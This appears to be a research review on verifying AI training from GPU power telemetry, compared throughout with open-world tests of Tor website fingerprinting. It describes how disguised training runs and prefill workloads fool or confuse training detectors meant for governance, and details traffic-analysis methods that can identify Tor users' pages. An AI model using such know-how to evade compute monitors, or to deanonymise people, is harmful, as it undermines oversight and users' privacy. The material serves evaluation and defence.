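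An accuracy below 50% on a yes-or-no question is worse than chance and suggests that the classifier gives nearly the same answer to every run. Training runs make up 62% of the whole collection, so a classifier that always answered "not training" would be right 38% of the time. A likely cause is that many features record absolute levels. The laptop GPU has 6 GB of memory and the B200 has 192 GB. A forest fitted to the laptop has no memory threshold above 6 GB, so it treats all larger values alike. In the version they propose to deploy, the researchers remove absolute levels from the stage that separates training from inference, partly so that it doesn't learn the characteristics of particular GPUs.

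They consider how well a detector trained on a single GPU type transfers to others irrelevant to governance, because a regulator could collect recordings from many types. That is reasonable for NVIDIA's chips, but all nine types are NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020, and data centres also use chips from AMD, Huawei and Google, whose counters may differ.

None of these tests uses unfamiliar workloads. When the researchers left the H200 out of the classifier's training data, the classifier had still learned from many of the same programs running on other GPUs. Its near-perfect transfer shows that it can recognise familiar workloads on new NVIDIA hardware.

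### A new recording of ordinary prefill

Kimpson tested the reverse case, with familiar hardware and different work. He also used an H200 and a Rogowski probe, but wrote his own workloads around a small language model with 168 million parameters. Unlike Gargiulo and Kulp, he recorded prefill and decode separately.

He downloaded their published traces and fitted two forests to them. The basic version learned from the 930 ordinary traces. The hardened version also learned from 680 traces of disguised training, which the earlier study had added to make the detector harder to fool. He then applied both to five-second windows of his own recordings, using the default threshold of 0.5:

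| Recording | Basic version: labelled as training | Hardened version: labelled as training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Decode | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training beside inference, two of three runs | 100% | 100% |
| Training beside inference, third run | 0% | 100% |

Neither classifier would be adequate for a verifier. The hardened one would report training whenever a server was processing prompts. The basic one made few such mistakes but missed an entire run in which training took place alongside inference. Kimpson points out that a verifier with only these two classifiers could not have predicted which of these failures would occur. He proposes a one-class detector fitted to permitted workloads.

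Before the tests on harder cases, each version had to label no more than 20% of ordinary inference windows as training. The hardened version passed with 16.7%, but errors on prefill were easy to overlook because there were 850 decode windows and only 170 prefill windows. Even a detector that got every prefill window wrong could pass. With equal numbers of each, the same detector would have mislabelled 50% of the windows.

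The two versions used the same features and were tested on the same recordings, so the difference between 2.4% and 100% must come from the 680 additional training traces. Adding examples of disguised training can extend the "training" class towards ordinary inference, and prefill was apparently close enough to be classified as training. Something similar may have happened to Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. Only training runs were disguised, so all their false alarms were on ordinary work, yet elsewhere they report perfect accuracy on undisguised runs. If that perfect score came from a classifier trained without disguised runs, adding them may have reduced its accuracy on ordinary work.

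### How far the prefill result can be trusted

The forests in this test are weaker than the originals. Kimpson recorded about 200,000 samples a second instead of 10 million, so he reduced the published traces to the same rate and used 25 features instead of 30. His version reached 90.8% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.891 when tested on the published traces, grouped by model. The lower rate can't explain the whole shortfall, because Gargiulo and Kulp reached 94.9% with about 153,000 samples a second.

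His equipment also lacked an anti-aliasing filter, so frequencies too high for the digitiser to record properly appeared as false lower ones. He estimates that this adds at most 0.32% to the signal's variance during training. It can matter far more when the GPU is idle and the true signal is weak. The published traces were filtered, so their features above about 10 kHz are not quite comparable with his.

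The smallest model in the earlier study is also about 24 times as large as his. At the same batch size and efficiency, a pass through his model would take about a twenty-fourth of the time, so any rhythm in the trace would be about 24 times as fast. A detector that relies on changes below 200 Hz might misclassify a workload with a much faster cycle.

All the prefill data also comes from a single 14-minute run. The hardened version was consistently wrong across the run's 170 windows, but together they are only one example of prefill. Another model, prompt length or batch size could give a different result.

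Kimpson offers some evidence that the sampling equipment isn't the whole explanation. He recorded 300 new traces with his own GPU and probe, following the design of the earlier study, and fitted a third forest to them. This forest had a macro F1 score of 0.933 on groups left out of its training data, but it also labelled all the prefill as training. The comparison isn't exact, because he set the new forest's threshold from recordings of decode and idle time instead of using 0.5. A forest that had learned from the prefill recording labelled only 4% of it as training.

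### Why prefill resembles training

Prefill is much the same computation as the forward pass of a training step, and the backward pass is mostly more large matrix multiplications over the same tokens. Decode, by contrast, spends much of its time waiting for memory.

Measurements confirm that prefill and decode load a GPU differently. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that prefill kept the GPU's cores much busier, while decode used more of the memory bandwidth. *AIMeter* (2025) reports that peak power in a test with the language model Llama 2 7B was nearly 90 watts higher during prefill than during decode.

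Rahman and Tajdari compared the arithmetic intensity of inference and training. They tried 286 configurations that involved no training on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) fell within training's range. Prefill with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly. A detector therefore can't recognise training by arithmetic intensity alone. The 35% is not a false positive rate, because the researchers chose the configurations to explore difficult cases and their classifier uses much more than intensity.

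Energy use has the same weakness as a signal of training. The researchers argue that training is hard to hide because it takes about three times as much energy per token as inference. But an observer outside the chip doesn't know how many tokens it has processed, and a server that prefills three tokens does about as much computation as a training run that processes one.

The remaining cue is the rhythm of repeated training steps. A server working through a long queue of similar batches may also have this rhythm, unlike one that receives prompts at random moments. Kimpson and colleagues warn that groups of servers used only for prefill or bulk model evaluation may show a cycle like that of training. Short pauses between batches could then resemble the pause for a weight update. Kimpson and colleagues did not trace the hardened forest's mistakes to particular features, so it isn't known whether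 this resemblance caused any of them.

Prefill can also take up much of the time spent serving a model. When Wang and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model that produced 128-token answers, prefill took longer than decode once the prompt exceeded about 2,000 tokens. A service that summarises reports could easily spend most of its time in prefill.

### New names and new kinds of work

The prefill failure is surprising because the inference recordings by Gargiulo and Kulp, from which the detectors learned, consist entirely of forward passes over whole texts, as in prefill. Decode was the unfamiliar workload, yet both versions classified it perfectly. Where a workload's traces fell relative to the decision boundary mattered more than whether the forests had learned from examples of it. Decode differs from training more than prefill does, so its traces fell on the correct side. Prefill on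 a small model, recorded with other equipment, had less room for error.

Holding out models by name rarely tests this part of the boundary. The 17 models had different names and sizes, but they did the same task on texts of the same length, and most used the same batch size. The detector was therefore fitted on many recordings of nearly the same work as each held-out model. Holding out a kind of work removes those recordings too, so the detector has to rely on whatever separates training from other workloads.

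*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reports a similar result for a verifier that recognises language-model training from a GPU's power readings. The verifier was fitted only to training runs of Llama models. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to the Llama runs. Training of BERT, an older text model that learns by filling in missing words, was near the boundary, and training of the image network ResNet-50 was far away. This is acceptable for a tool meant to find only language-model training, but a general detector of training with the same distances would recognise a new family of similar models and miss a different kind of network.

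Kimpson and colleagues found a sharper contrast between familiar and unfamiliar workloads in simulated power traces. They built three detectors, including a random forest modelled on Rahman and Tajdari's. All three separated training from inference perfectly, even when the length of the traces, the speed of the training cycle and the noise changed. The researchers then set each detector to raise false alarms on 1% of inference traces and tested it on five other loads that were not training. Each detector labelled at least 97% of the traces from every load as training.

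The loads included a non-AI program with a repeating cycle, a power controller that switched back and forth, and inference requests that arrived in regular bursts. Two others performed all or most of the calculations of a training step without updating a model. The 97% shows that a detector can pass every test on variations of familiar work and still fail almost completely on other kinds. The researchers deliberately gave these loads a training-like rhythm, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary programs would cause false alarms.

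Deliberate disguise also makes detection harder. In the two original studies, detection rates for some disguises absent from the training data fell to between 43% and 88%, although the dip rule raised Gargiulo and Kulp's rates back to at least 98%.

Rahman and Tajdari could run a stricter test on existing recordings by leaving out a whole kind of workload at a time, instead of one program: first all the cryptocurrency mining, then all the rendering and video work, then all the scientific computing. For inference, they could leave out speech recognition or image generation. Reporting results for each kind separately would avoid another figure like the 16.7%, which hid a complete failure on prefill because decode was so plentiful.

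If a detector made no errors on five randomly chosen kinds of workload, the 95% upper limit on its error rate for new kinds would still be about 45%. Testing it on another hundred language models would not lower that limit, because they are all the same kind of workload.

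## How did website fingerprinting research leave the closed world?

Researchers have so far tested detectors of neural network training on only a few kinds of unfamiliar program. Unfamiliar web pages are much easier to collect, and by 2018 researchers were testing website fingerprinting on 20,000 of them at a time. These tests revealed differences between classifiers that closed-world accuracy did not show. In one study, two classifiers both identified about 90% of pages from a fixed list, but their false positive rates on other pages were 0.6% and 6%.

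### Guessing a page from encrypted traffic

Tor is a network that hides which websites its users visit. It passes each connection through a chain of relays, typically three, and encrypts the data in layers, so no relay knows both the user and the website. An eavesdropper between the user and the first relay, such as an internet provider, can't read the traffic or see where it is going, but can record when packets pass and in which direction. Tor sends data in cells of 512 bytes, which hides the original packet sizes but not the total amount of data or the order of requests and replies, so a page with many images still produces a different pattern from a page of plain text.

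The eavesdropper exploits these patterns by visiting pages over Tor, recording the traffic and training a classifier on the recordings. Workload fingerprinting uses the same method but records power draw instead of packets. Most website fingerprinting studies test whether a classifier can recognise a single page, usually a site's home page, rather than a whole website.

Early studies of Tor used a fixed list of pages. Panchenko, Niessen and colleagues (2011), in *Website Fingerprinting in Onion Routing Based Anonymization Networks*, started from a list of 775 pages on which the best earlier classifier had been right only 3% of the time. They reached 55%, and much of the gain came from better recordings. In the Tor network, 36% of pages had not finished loading when the recording stopped, and waiting longer raised the accuracy of their basic classifier from 11% to 31%. New features, such as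 the total data sent in each direction, raised it to 47%, and removing redirects, duplicates and incomplete pages raised it to 55%.

### The first open-world test on Tor

Panchenko and colleagues then ran the first open-world test on Tor. An earlier paper by Sun, Simon and colleagues, *Statistical Identification of Encrypted Web Browsing Traffic* (2002), studied a large sample of pages over simpler connections, using the number and sizes of the files on each page, which encryption often failed to hide. *I Know Why You Went to the Clinic* (2014) lists it as an open-world study with 2,000 monitored pages among 100,000, a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 1.5%. Newer web protocols send many files over one connection, so an eavesdropper can no longer easily tell the files apart.

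The 2011 test imagines a government that wants to detect visits to five censored pages and doesn't care which other pages people visit. The five are the monitored set, and all other pages are unmonitored. The researchers trained the classifier on 35 recordings of each monitored page and one recording each of 4,000 unmonitored pages, which they drew at random from the million most popular. They tested it on 25 new recordings of each monitored page and one recording each of 1,000 unmonitored pages that were not in the training data. They repeated this 20 times with new random pages, for each of three monitored sets:

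| Monitored pages | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sexually explicit pages | 56.0% | 0.89% |
| Most popular pages | 73.0% | 0.05% |
| Randomly chosen pages | 56.5% | 0.23% |

The false positive rate for one set of pages was almost 18 times that for another, so a result for five pages is weak evidence about the rate for a different five. The most popular pages included Google's home page, which is easy to recognise because it is exceptionally small. The lowest rate is also based on only about ten errors, or 0.05% of the 20,000 unmonitored visits across all runs.

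In two further experiments, the false positive rate rose with more monitored pages and fell with more unmonitored training pages. It was 0.08% with one monitored page and 2.27% with 50, because each additional monitored page is another that an unmonitored page might resemble. With 2,000 unmonitored training pages, the classifier recognised 67.5% of monitored visits and the false positive rate was just under 1%. With 4,000, the false positive rate fell below 0.5%, but the classifier recognised only 55.5% of monitored visits.

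The unmonitored test pages were new to the classifier, but they came from the same population as the 4,000 it had trained on. The test therefore measures how well the class "other" generalizes from one random sample of popular pages to another. Gargiulo and Kulp's "non-AI" class had only 25 training workloads, which were not a random sample of the programs that GPUs run.

### Perry's critique

In 2013 Mike Perry, a Tor developer, argued in the Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* that these attacks would fail in practice. His first argument was that the more pages people can visit, the more likely it is that one of them produces nearly the same traffic as a monitored page. There are even more traffic patterns than pages, because a page loads differently depending on whether the browser has stored parts of it, runs scripts or blocks advertisements. Those three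 choices alone give eight patterns per page. A lookalike page also causes a false alarm every time someone visits it, so watching for longer doesn't average the error away.

His other argument is that even a small false positive rate ruins the result when people load many pages. If the rate is *f* and a user loads *N* different pages, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>

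With a false positive rate of 0.2%, which Perry considered typical of the published studies, 18% of innocent users would trigger an alarm within 100 page loads and 86.5% within 1,000. The formula assumes that the pages are different and the errors independent. Among people who keep returning to the same few pages, some would trigger alarms repeatedly and others never would.

Perry also calculated that if one visit in 1,000 is to a censored page, a classifier with a 60% true positive rate and a 0.5% false positive rate would raise alarms that are correct only about 10% of the time. A censor who blocked traffic based on these alarms would mostly block harmless pages.

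Tao Wang, who led one of the studies that Perry criticised, replied in the comments that an eavesdropper could use alarms to narrow down a group of suspects, rather than accuse everyone whose traffic caused one. Suppose someone publishes a blog post at a known time, when 1,000 people are using Tor. With a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, the classifier would probably pick out the blogger and about two other people. One more post might be enough to identify the blogger. Perry conceded this case, but called it narrow because the eavesdropper needs to know the time and the possible suspects beforehand.

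Wang also disputed the argument about the number of pages. He noted that adding pages increases the number of visits as well as the number of false alarms, so the false positive rate may not change. Perry had cited a graph by Panchenko and colleagues as evidence that performance falls as the number of possible pages grows. As Wang pointed out, the graph varies the number of unmonitored pages used for training, so it shows the trade-off between true and false positives described above and doesn't support Perry's claim.

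### Changing one condition at a time

By then, two research groups had reported accuracies above 90% on lists of 100 pages. Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014), in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, examined the assumptions behind such figures. They recorded the home pages of the 100 most popular sites more than 50 times, under different conditions. They trained a classifier on one set of recordings and tested it both under the same conditions and with one condition changed. They tried several classifiers, which lost accuracy in similar ways, and mainly reported results for one that compares the sequences of cells in two traces.

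| Condition | Training | Changed test | Accuracy, same condition | Accuracy, changed condition |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Open tabs | One page at a time | Second page loading in the background | 77.1% | 7.9% to 9.8% |
| Browser version | 3.5 | 3.5.2.1 | 76.4% | 72.4% |
| Browser version | 3.5 | 2.4.7 | 76.4% | 16.3% |
| Browser version | 3.5.2.1 | 2.4.7 | 79.6% | 6.5% |
| Location | Singapore | New York | 76.4% | 68.5% |
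| Location | Leuven | New York | 67.0% | 8.8% |
| Location | Leuven | Singapore | 67.0% | 9.3% |

A second open tab made the classifier nearly useless, even though the researchers counted an answer as correct if it named either page. Varying the delay between the two pages from half a second to five seconds made little difference. Having fewer candidate pages did not help either, as the accuracy of other classifiers also collapsed on a list of only 16.

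The effect depended on the size of the change. A minor browser update lowered accuracy by four points, while a major one lowered it by 60. Traces collected in Singapore and New York were similar, perhaps because both machines were in the same company's data centres, whereas the machine in Leuven was on a university network.

Some of these comparisons may involve several changes at once. Judging by the paper's list of recordings, the data for version 2.4.7 came from Leuven in early February and the data for version 3.5.2.1 from New York in late March. If so, location and elapsed time may have contributed to the fall from 79.6% to 6.5%.

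Time alone can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy because web pages change constantly. Google's German home page, for example, produced clearly larger traces when it showed a special drawing for Valentine's Day. When Juarez and colleagues tested a classifier on progressively newer recordings of the same 100 pages, its accuracy fell below 50% in less than ten days.

The correct page was among the known ones in all of these tests, so any errors on unfamiliar pages would add to these losses. Network classifiers had similar losses when researchers trained them on one GPU or software library and tested them on another. But Panchenko, Lanze and colleagues (2016), in *Website Fingerprinting at Internet Scale*, object that a realistic attacker would train on several browser versions and settings, which Juarez and colleagues did not try. Xiao and colleagues took the same approach when they trained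 their layer-reading system on two libraries.

### About 35,000 pages and a verification step

Juarez and colleagues also ran an open-world test in which the monitored pages were the home pages of Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter. They trained the classifier on these four and the other 96 pages in the top 100, then tested it on about 34,600 less popular pages. As the number of test pages grew, the true positive rate stayed near 80% and the false positive rate levelled off at about 2.6%. This supports Wang's point that the false positive rate need not keep rising.

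Precision again depends on the base rate. If people visited 30,000 pages equally often, only 0.4% of alarms would be correct. The researchers therefore also used browsing logs from a study in which 80 paid participants did office work. The four home pages made up 3.5% of visits in those logs, which would make 53% of alarms correct. Four less popular pages made up 0.5% of visits, which would make about 13% of alarms correct at the same error rates (the paper prints 0.13%, apparently a fraction written as a percentage).

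For a harder test, the researchers picked 100 addresses from each of three participants' logs, recorded those pages over Tor and gave them to a classifier trained on the top 100 home pages. It could only output one of those 100 sites, and 1,103 of its 1,200 predictions were wrong. In 824 cases, the right site was on the popularity list. If this means the 100 training sites, about two-thirds of the errors were on known sites. People mostly visited inner pages, such as search results or their own profiles, rather than home pages. In the terms used for neural networks, inner pages of a known site are unseen variants, and on this reading they caused more errors than unknown sites did.

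To reduce false alarms, Juarez and colleagues added a verification step called Classify-Verify. The classifier picks the most likely page, and the software then checks either that page's probability or how far it exceeds the second-highest probability. If the value is below a threshold, the software answers "unknown". The researchers set the threshold by cross-validation, weighting precision more than recall. In the largest open-world test, the threshold was about 0.21, compared with 0.01 for a random guess among 100 pages.

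False positives in that test fell 64%, from 647 to 235, with no loss of true positives. On the pages from the browsing logs, wrong answers fell from 1,103 to about 181, but correct ones also fell, from 97 to 59, so only about a quarter of the remaining answers were correct. The most difficult errors occurred when an unmonitored page closely resembled a monitored one and the classifier was confident. Juarez and colleagues conclude that verification helps but doesn't solve the problem.

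### Better classifiers

*Effective Attacks and Provable Defenses for Website Fingerprinting* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2014) presented a classifier with far fewer false positives. The classifier compares a new trace with every training trace to find its nearest neighbours. It labels the new trace as a monitored page only if all these neighbours come from that page. Otherwise, it labels the trace "unmonitored".

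The researchers monitored 100 pages that China, the United Kingdom or Saudi Arabia blocked, and used 5,000 popular pages as the unmonitored set. They used cross-validation so that the classifier was never tested on an unmonitored page it had trained on.

| Classifier | Closed-world accuracy | Open-world true positive rate | Open-world false positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier classifier | 90% | 83% | 6% |
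| New classifier | 91% | 85% | 0.6% |
| New classifier, stricter setting | – | 76% | 0.1% |

The new classifier raises only a tenth as many false alarms as the earlier one, but a closed-world test would have given almost no reason to prefer it. Wang and colleagues calculate that if 1% of visits are to monitored pages, at least 80% of the new classifier's alarms are correct, compared with 12% of the earlier one's. The 80% figure seems to require the stricter setting, because at a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 0.6%, 59% of alarms are correct.

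Four years later, *Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam, Juarez and colleagues, 2018) used a convolutional neural network that learns its own features from the direction of each cell. The network was 98.3% accurate on a closed list of 95 sites, with 1,000 recordings of each. For the open-world test, the researchers added 20,000 unmonitored sites to the training data and tested on 20,000 others. The true positive rate was 95.7% and the false positive rate was 0.7%. At a threshold tuned for high precision, 99% of alarms were correct and the classifier found 94% of monitored visits.

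That precision depends on the test's unusually high base rate. Monitored sites supplied about a third of the test recordings (9,500 of 29,500). If they made up 1% of visits, only about 58% of alarms would be correct at the same true and false positive rates. Later studies make this dependence explicit by reporting r-precision, the precision at a stated ratio of unmonitored to monitored visits. The recordings also came from automated browsers, so the test didn't include the varied behaviour of real Tor users.

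### More than 100,000 pages

In 2016, Panchenko and colleagues directly tested what happens as the number of possible pages grows. Earlier studies had mostly used home pages, but people often follow links to articles or profiles. The researchers therefore collected about 120,000 pages from links on Twitter, search results, random clicks on popular sites and a list of pages blocked in China. They chose 1,125 as monitored pages and trained a separate classifier for each.

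The table shows how many monitored pages the classifiers could recognise at a given standard. The results are for an easier version of the test, which left out other pages from the monitored page's site.

| Standard | 1,000 unmonitored pages | 111,884 unmonitored pages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision of at least 80% | More than 80% of monitored pages | About 40% |
| Recall of at least 50% | Almost all | Fewer than 50% |
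| Recall of at least 90% | About 60% | Fewer than 5% |

Precision fell partly because each monitored page had only 40 recordings, so its share of the data dropped from about 4% to 0.04%. This would have lowered precision even with constant error rates. It would not by itself have lowered recall, but the classifiers also trained on more unmonitored pages in the larger test, which probably made them less likely to report a monitored one, as in the 2011 experiment.

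In another experiment, the researchers kept the unmonitored training pages at 5,000 and increased only the number of test pages. With 20,000 unmonitored pages, 20 of 1,000 monitored pages had no lookalikes that fooled the classifier. With 100,000, every monitored page had at least eight. Perry was right that lookalikes become unavoidable in a large enough world. Wang's point also holds, since eight pages in 100,000 is a false positive rate of only 0.008%.

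With a large unmonitored set, precision and recall held up better for recognising whole websites than for recognising single pages, which the closed-world results had not suggested. On a closed list of 20 sites, accuracy was 99% when every recording was of a home page and 82% when the recordings were of different pages within each site. Accuracy was about 70% when the classifier trained on 20 pages from each site and had to recognise 30 others. Panchenko and colleagues conclude that the attack can't reliably convict anyone of visiting a particular page, but may help to narrow down a set of suspects.

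*How Unique is Your .onion?* (2017) summarises the results of Juarez and Panchenko as showing that the attacks do much worse in realistic conditions and don't scale to the whole web. But an eavesdropper who can first tell that someone is visiting an onion service, a site that exists only within Tor, has far fewer pages to choose from.

### When a higher score means little

An open-world test can still produce a misleading score. Panchenko and colleagues note that a classifier that labels every page unmonitored is 99.9% accurate on a test set of 40 recordings of a monitored page and 50,000 unmonitored pages.

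The false positive rate also depends on which errors researchers count. On Wang and colleagues' data, the 2016 classifier had a false positive rate of 2.0% if only unmonitored pages could cause a false positive, and 9.6% if mistaking one monitored page for another also counted. Someone who wants to know whether a user visited any monitored page can use the lower figure, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which page.

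A side channel inside a computer gives a clear example of a score that rises for the wrong reason. Shusterman, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Prime+Probe 1, JavaScript 0*, identified websites from activity in a processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. In the closed world, the classifier chose among 100 popular sites. For the open world, the researchers added 5,000 traces of other websites, which the classifier had to label as "other". They tested two ways of measuring cache activity:

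| Method | Accuracy, closed world | Accuracy, open world | F1, closed world | F1, open world |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Script on a web page | 74.5% | 80.2% | 70% | 67% |
| No script | 48.8% | 60.9% | 48% | 45% |

Although the open world is supposed to be harder, accuracy rose there by 6 and 12 points for the two methods because of the large new "other" class. According to Shusterman and colleagues, a classifier that always answered "other" would score about 30%, compared with 1% for guessing among the 100 sites. The F1 score, which is less sensitive to the size of the largest class, fell by three points for both methods.

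The script-based method could even have reached this higher accuracy while recognising the 100 sites less well. The test included 10,000 traces of those sites and 5,000 of others. If the method correctly classified 95% of the others, its overall accuracy of 80.2% means that it identified about 73% of the traces from the 100 sites, a slightly smaller share than in the closed world.

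## What did tests on real web traffic show, and does the lesson carry over?

In the website fingerprinting tests described so far, automated browsers loaded both the monitored and unmonitored pages. Two later studies used the traffic of real Tor users. The first, from 2022, concluded that the attack probably works only for someone interested in a handful of sites, but the second, from March 2026, found it highly effective.

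Real Tor traffic differs greatly from visits to a list of popular home pages. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024), in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, recorded 13.9 million circuits in 2023. A circuit is a chain of relays, and Tor Browser uses a separate one for each website. Half of the circuits carried no more than 25 cells, or about 10 KB of content. More than 90% of web pages are larger than 450 KB, so most circuits can't have loaded a whole page. About 80% of the 1.14 million domains in the data appeared only once. The 28 earlier datasets they surveyed contained only web traffic, mostly from popular pages.

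### Training where the website is visible

An eavesdropper near the user can't label real traffic, because encryption hides the destination. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, solved this by running an exit relay, the last relay in the circuit. An exit relay looks up the domain of each website, such as example.com, so its operator can label the traffic but can't tell who is visiting. An attacker could therefore train a classifier on traffic from an exit relay and use it at an entry relay, where the attacker can identify the user but not the website.

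The researchers did not try this on real users because it could have revealed which sites they visited. In their main test, they trained and tested the classifier at the exit relay. During one week in July 2020, the classifier processed 3.9 million traces from 671,149 websites, predicting the site for each trace before receiving the correct label. Accuracy was above 95% with five popular monitored sites, at most 80% with 25 and about 60% with roughly 100.

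Accuracy varied widely between sites. When the researchers chose 1,000 sites of varying popularity, overall accuracy was again about 60%, but the classifier missed more than three-quarters of the visits to 262 of the 307 sites that appeared in the traffic. One site with over 15,000 visits, which the classifier recognised almost perfectly, raised the average. The researchers suspect that these visits were Tor Browser checking for updates.

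In another experiment, a classifier had to separate visits to five monitored sites from all other traffic. Its average precision, a summary of precision across thresholds, was 0.52 when it trained on real visits and 0.03 when it trained on visits by an automated browser. The automated browser loaded each page only ten times, while each of the five sites had at least 100 real visits, so the amount of data may explain part of the gap. For a different set of five sites, average precision was only 0.02 even with real training data.

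Cherubin and colleagues used their own automated visits, in a closed world, to estimate how moving the classifier to an entry relay affects accuracy. It fell from 91% to 86% with five sites, from 76% to 65% with 50, and from 52% to 34% with 750.

### Real background, automated visits

Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, ran an entry relay and recorded two kinds of traffic there. The background traffic came from real users. The researchers stored the time and direction of each cell, but not the users' addresses or destinations. The monitored visits came from the researchers' own computers in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. For the main dataset, each computer loaded 103 known pages at least 200 times.

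The researchers had no labels for the background traffic, so they had to treat all of it as unmonitored. If a background user visited a monitored page and the classifier recognised it, they would count the correct detection as a false alarm. To make such errors rare, they chose monitored pages from sites outside the 10,000 most popular, and they estimate that at most one background visit in 10,000 would be to any of these pages.

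The full collection contains about 805,000 traces, but only about 112,000 come from real users. For the main dataset, the researchers kept about 1% of the background circuits, mostly because they discarded those with fewer than 200 cells. An attacker could apply the same filter, and keeping the smaller circuits would have made the test too easy, since even the smallest monitored page produced about 300 cells.

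In the main test, the classifiers trained on monitored visits from Australia and had to recognise visits from Canada. The background traffic in the test was a month newer than in the training data. The best classifier, the 2018 neural network Deep Fingerprinting, reached a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922. These figures assume ten unmonitored visits for each monitored one, a base rate of 9%. They may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers apparently chose the decision threshold using the same test traces.

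On the 2018 laboratory data, the same network had a precision of 0.951 and a recall of 0.940, so real background traffic hardly changed its performance. Other classifiers did much worse when the location changed, as their F1 scores show:

| Classifier | Laboratory data | Trained on Australia, tested on Canada | Trained and tested on both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| k-fingerprinting | 0.825 | 0.430 | 0.942 |
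| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.945 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.921 | 0.872 | 0.964 |
| Robust Fingerprinting | 0.964 | 0.046 | 0.974 |
| Holmes | 0.950 | 0.009 | 0.953 |

The two classifiers that did best on the laboratory data did worst when the location changed. Both rely heavily on timing, and a round trip to the relay took 223 milliseconds from Australia but 68 from Canada. Deep Fingerprinting uses only the direction of each cell, so the delay barely affected it. All five classifiers did well when the training data included both locations, which suggests that the change of location caused the failures, not the real background traffic.

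### Why the verdicts differ

Shadbeh and colleagues suggest three reasons why their results are better than those from 2022. First, Cherubin and colleagues trained their classifier on traces from the exit, where cells arrive at different times and sometimes in a different order than at the entry. Second, an exit relay reveals only the domain, so Cherubin and colleagues had to treat all of a website's pages as one class, and the page in a test might never have appeared in the training data. Shadbeh and colleagues labelled each page separately. Third, they had more training data, whereas some classes in the earlier study had as few as ten traces. They can't tell which reason matters most because Cherubin and colleagues kept no traces, to protect users.

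They doubt that the relay's position is the main reason. An earlier study had used a network simulation to convert exit traces into entry traces, and its classifiers still had a median F1 score of only 0.35. But *CELLSHIFT* (Jansen, 2026) found that the converted traces resembled real entry traces less than unconverted exit traces did, so the low score is weak evidence about position.

Jansen, who also worked on the 2022 study, developed another method that estimates network delays from the exit traces and adjusts their times to account for them. For training, it produces several copies of each trace with different delays. In a closed world of 100 real websites, this raised Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy from 46% to 70%. Position and delay matter, but 70% is far below the 98% that Deep Fingerprinting reached on 95 sites visited by an automated browser.

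The studies also differ in who made the monitored visits in the test:

| Study | Monitored visits in the test | Label | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherubin and colleagues, main test | Real users | Domain | Real | Over 95% accuracy with 5 sites, about 60% with 100 |
| Jansen | Real users, with adjusted times | Domain | None | 70% accuracy with 100 sites |
| *Beyond a Single Perspective* | Real users | Domain | Real | At best 50% precision with equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored visits, 36% with five times as many unmonitored |
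| Shadbeh and colleagues | Researchers' computers | Page | Real | 96% precision and 92% recall with 103 pages |

*Beyond a Single Perspective* uses the recordings by Jansen, Wails and Johnson, and its result is much worse than Shadbeh and colleagues' result. Both tests use real background traffic, so the background alone is unlikely to explain the low precision. The variety of real visits to a domain is a more likely explanation, because people open different pages, use different browser versions and stop loading a page halfway through.

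Shadbeh and colleagues say that Cherubin and colleagues also tested automated visits against real background traffic at an entry relay, which would make training the main difference between the studies. However, the 2022 test at the entry relay was a closed world with no background traffic, and the figures for 5, 25 and 100 sites come from real visits at the exit. The newer study therefore doesn't refute these figures. It shows that an eavesdropper can pick out a particular page from real traffic when the page loads normally, which is easier than recognising any visit to a website.

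### What is still artificial in the newer study

The monitored visits are the main artificial part of the test. The researchers' computers opened one page at a time and let it finish loading, and pages that repeatedly showed a bot check were excluded. The researchers argue that real visits would look similar, because Tor Browser deletes cookies when it closes and gives all users nearly the same settings. They also argue that many sensitive pages, such as guides for protesters, are static. Their argument is plausible for static pages, but the study doesn't cover pages that change with each visitor, which are common on the most popular sites. The researchers say the next step is a test with real, well-labelled monitored visits.

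The 9% base rate is also assumed rather than measured from how often people visit the monitored pages. The main dataset predates Conflux, a Tor feature that splits a page's traffic between two circuits. Deep Fingerprinting's F1 score fell from 0.939 to 0.379 when the entry relay carried only one of those circuits, though an internet provider would still observe both.

One test on real traffic confirmed a classifier's laboratory score, but other tests on real traffic produced much lower scores. The laboratory scores did not predict which would happen, so researchers have to measure the effect of a realistic background.

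### Where chip workloads are similar

Researchers choose which chip workloads to record, just as they choose which pages to load in automated web visits, but a classifier in use will also receive data from other workloads. For example, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded single operations running in a loop, which represent a normal day in a data centre about as poorly as 100 home pages represent a day of browsing.

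Some classifiers that identify neural networks lost 20 points or more on a different GPU, much as the web traffic classifiers failed between Australia and Canada. In both fields, training on several set-ups helped. More background data also helped on Tor, where increasing it from 2,000 to 20,000 training traces reduced Deep Fingerprinting's false positive rate from about 0.8% to 0.2% at 90% recall. Most detectors of AI training have learned from far fewer kinds of background workloads.

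Both kinds of signal also change over time. Shadbeh and colleagues trained Deep Fingerprinting once and tested it on newer recordings of the same pages. Its F1 score fell from 0.967 to 0.854 after two months and to 0.685 after six. Maia and colleagues warned that software updates can likewise alter a chip's signal. A detector of training might become outdated at a different rate, because its classes are much broader than single pages.

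### Where the analogy breaks down

Pages on the same website can produce very different traffic, whereas training runs share physical features because they perform similar steps. A detector that relies on these features, such as Rahman and Tajdari's, can therefore recognise previously unseen training runs if they work in the usual way.

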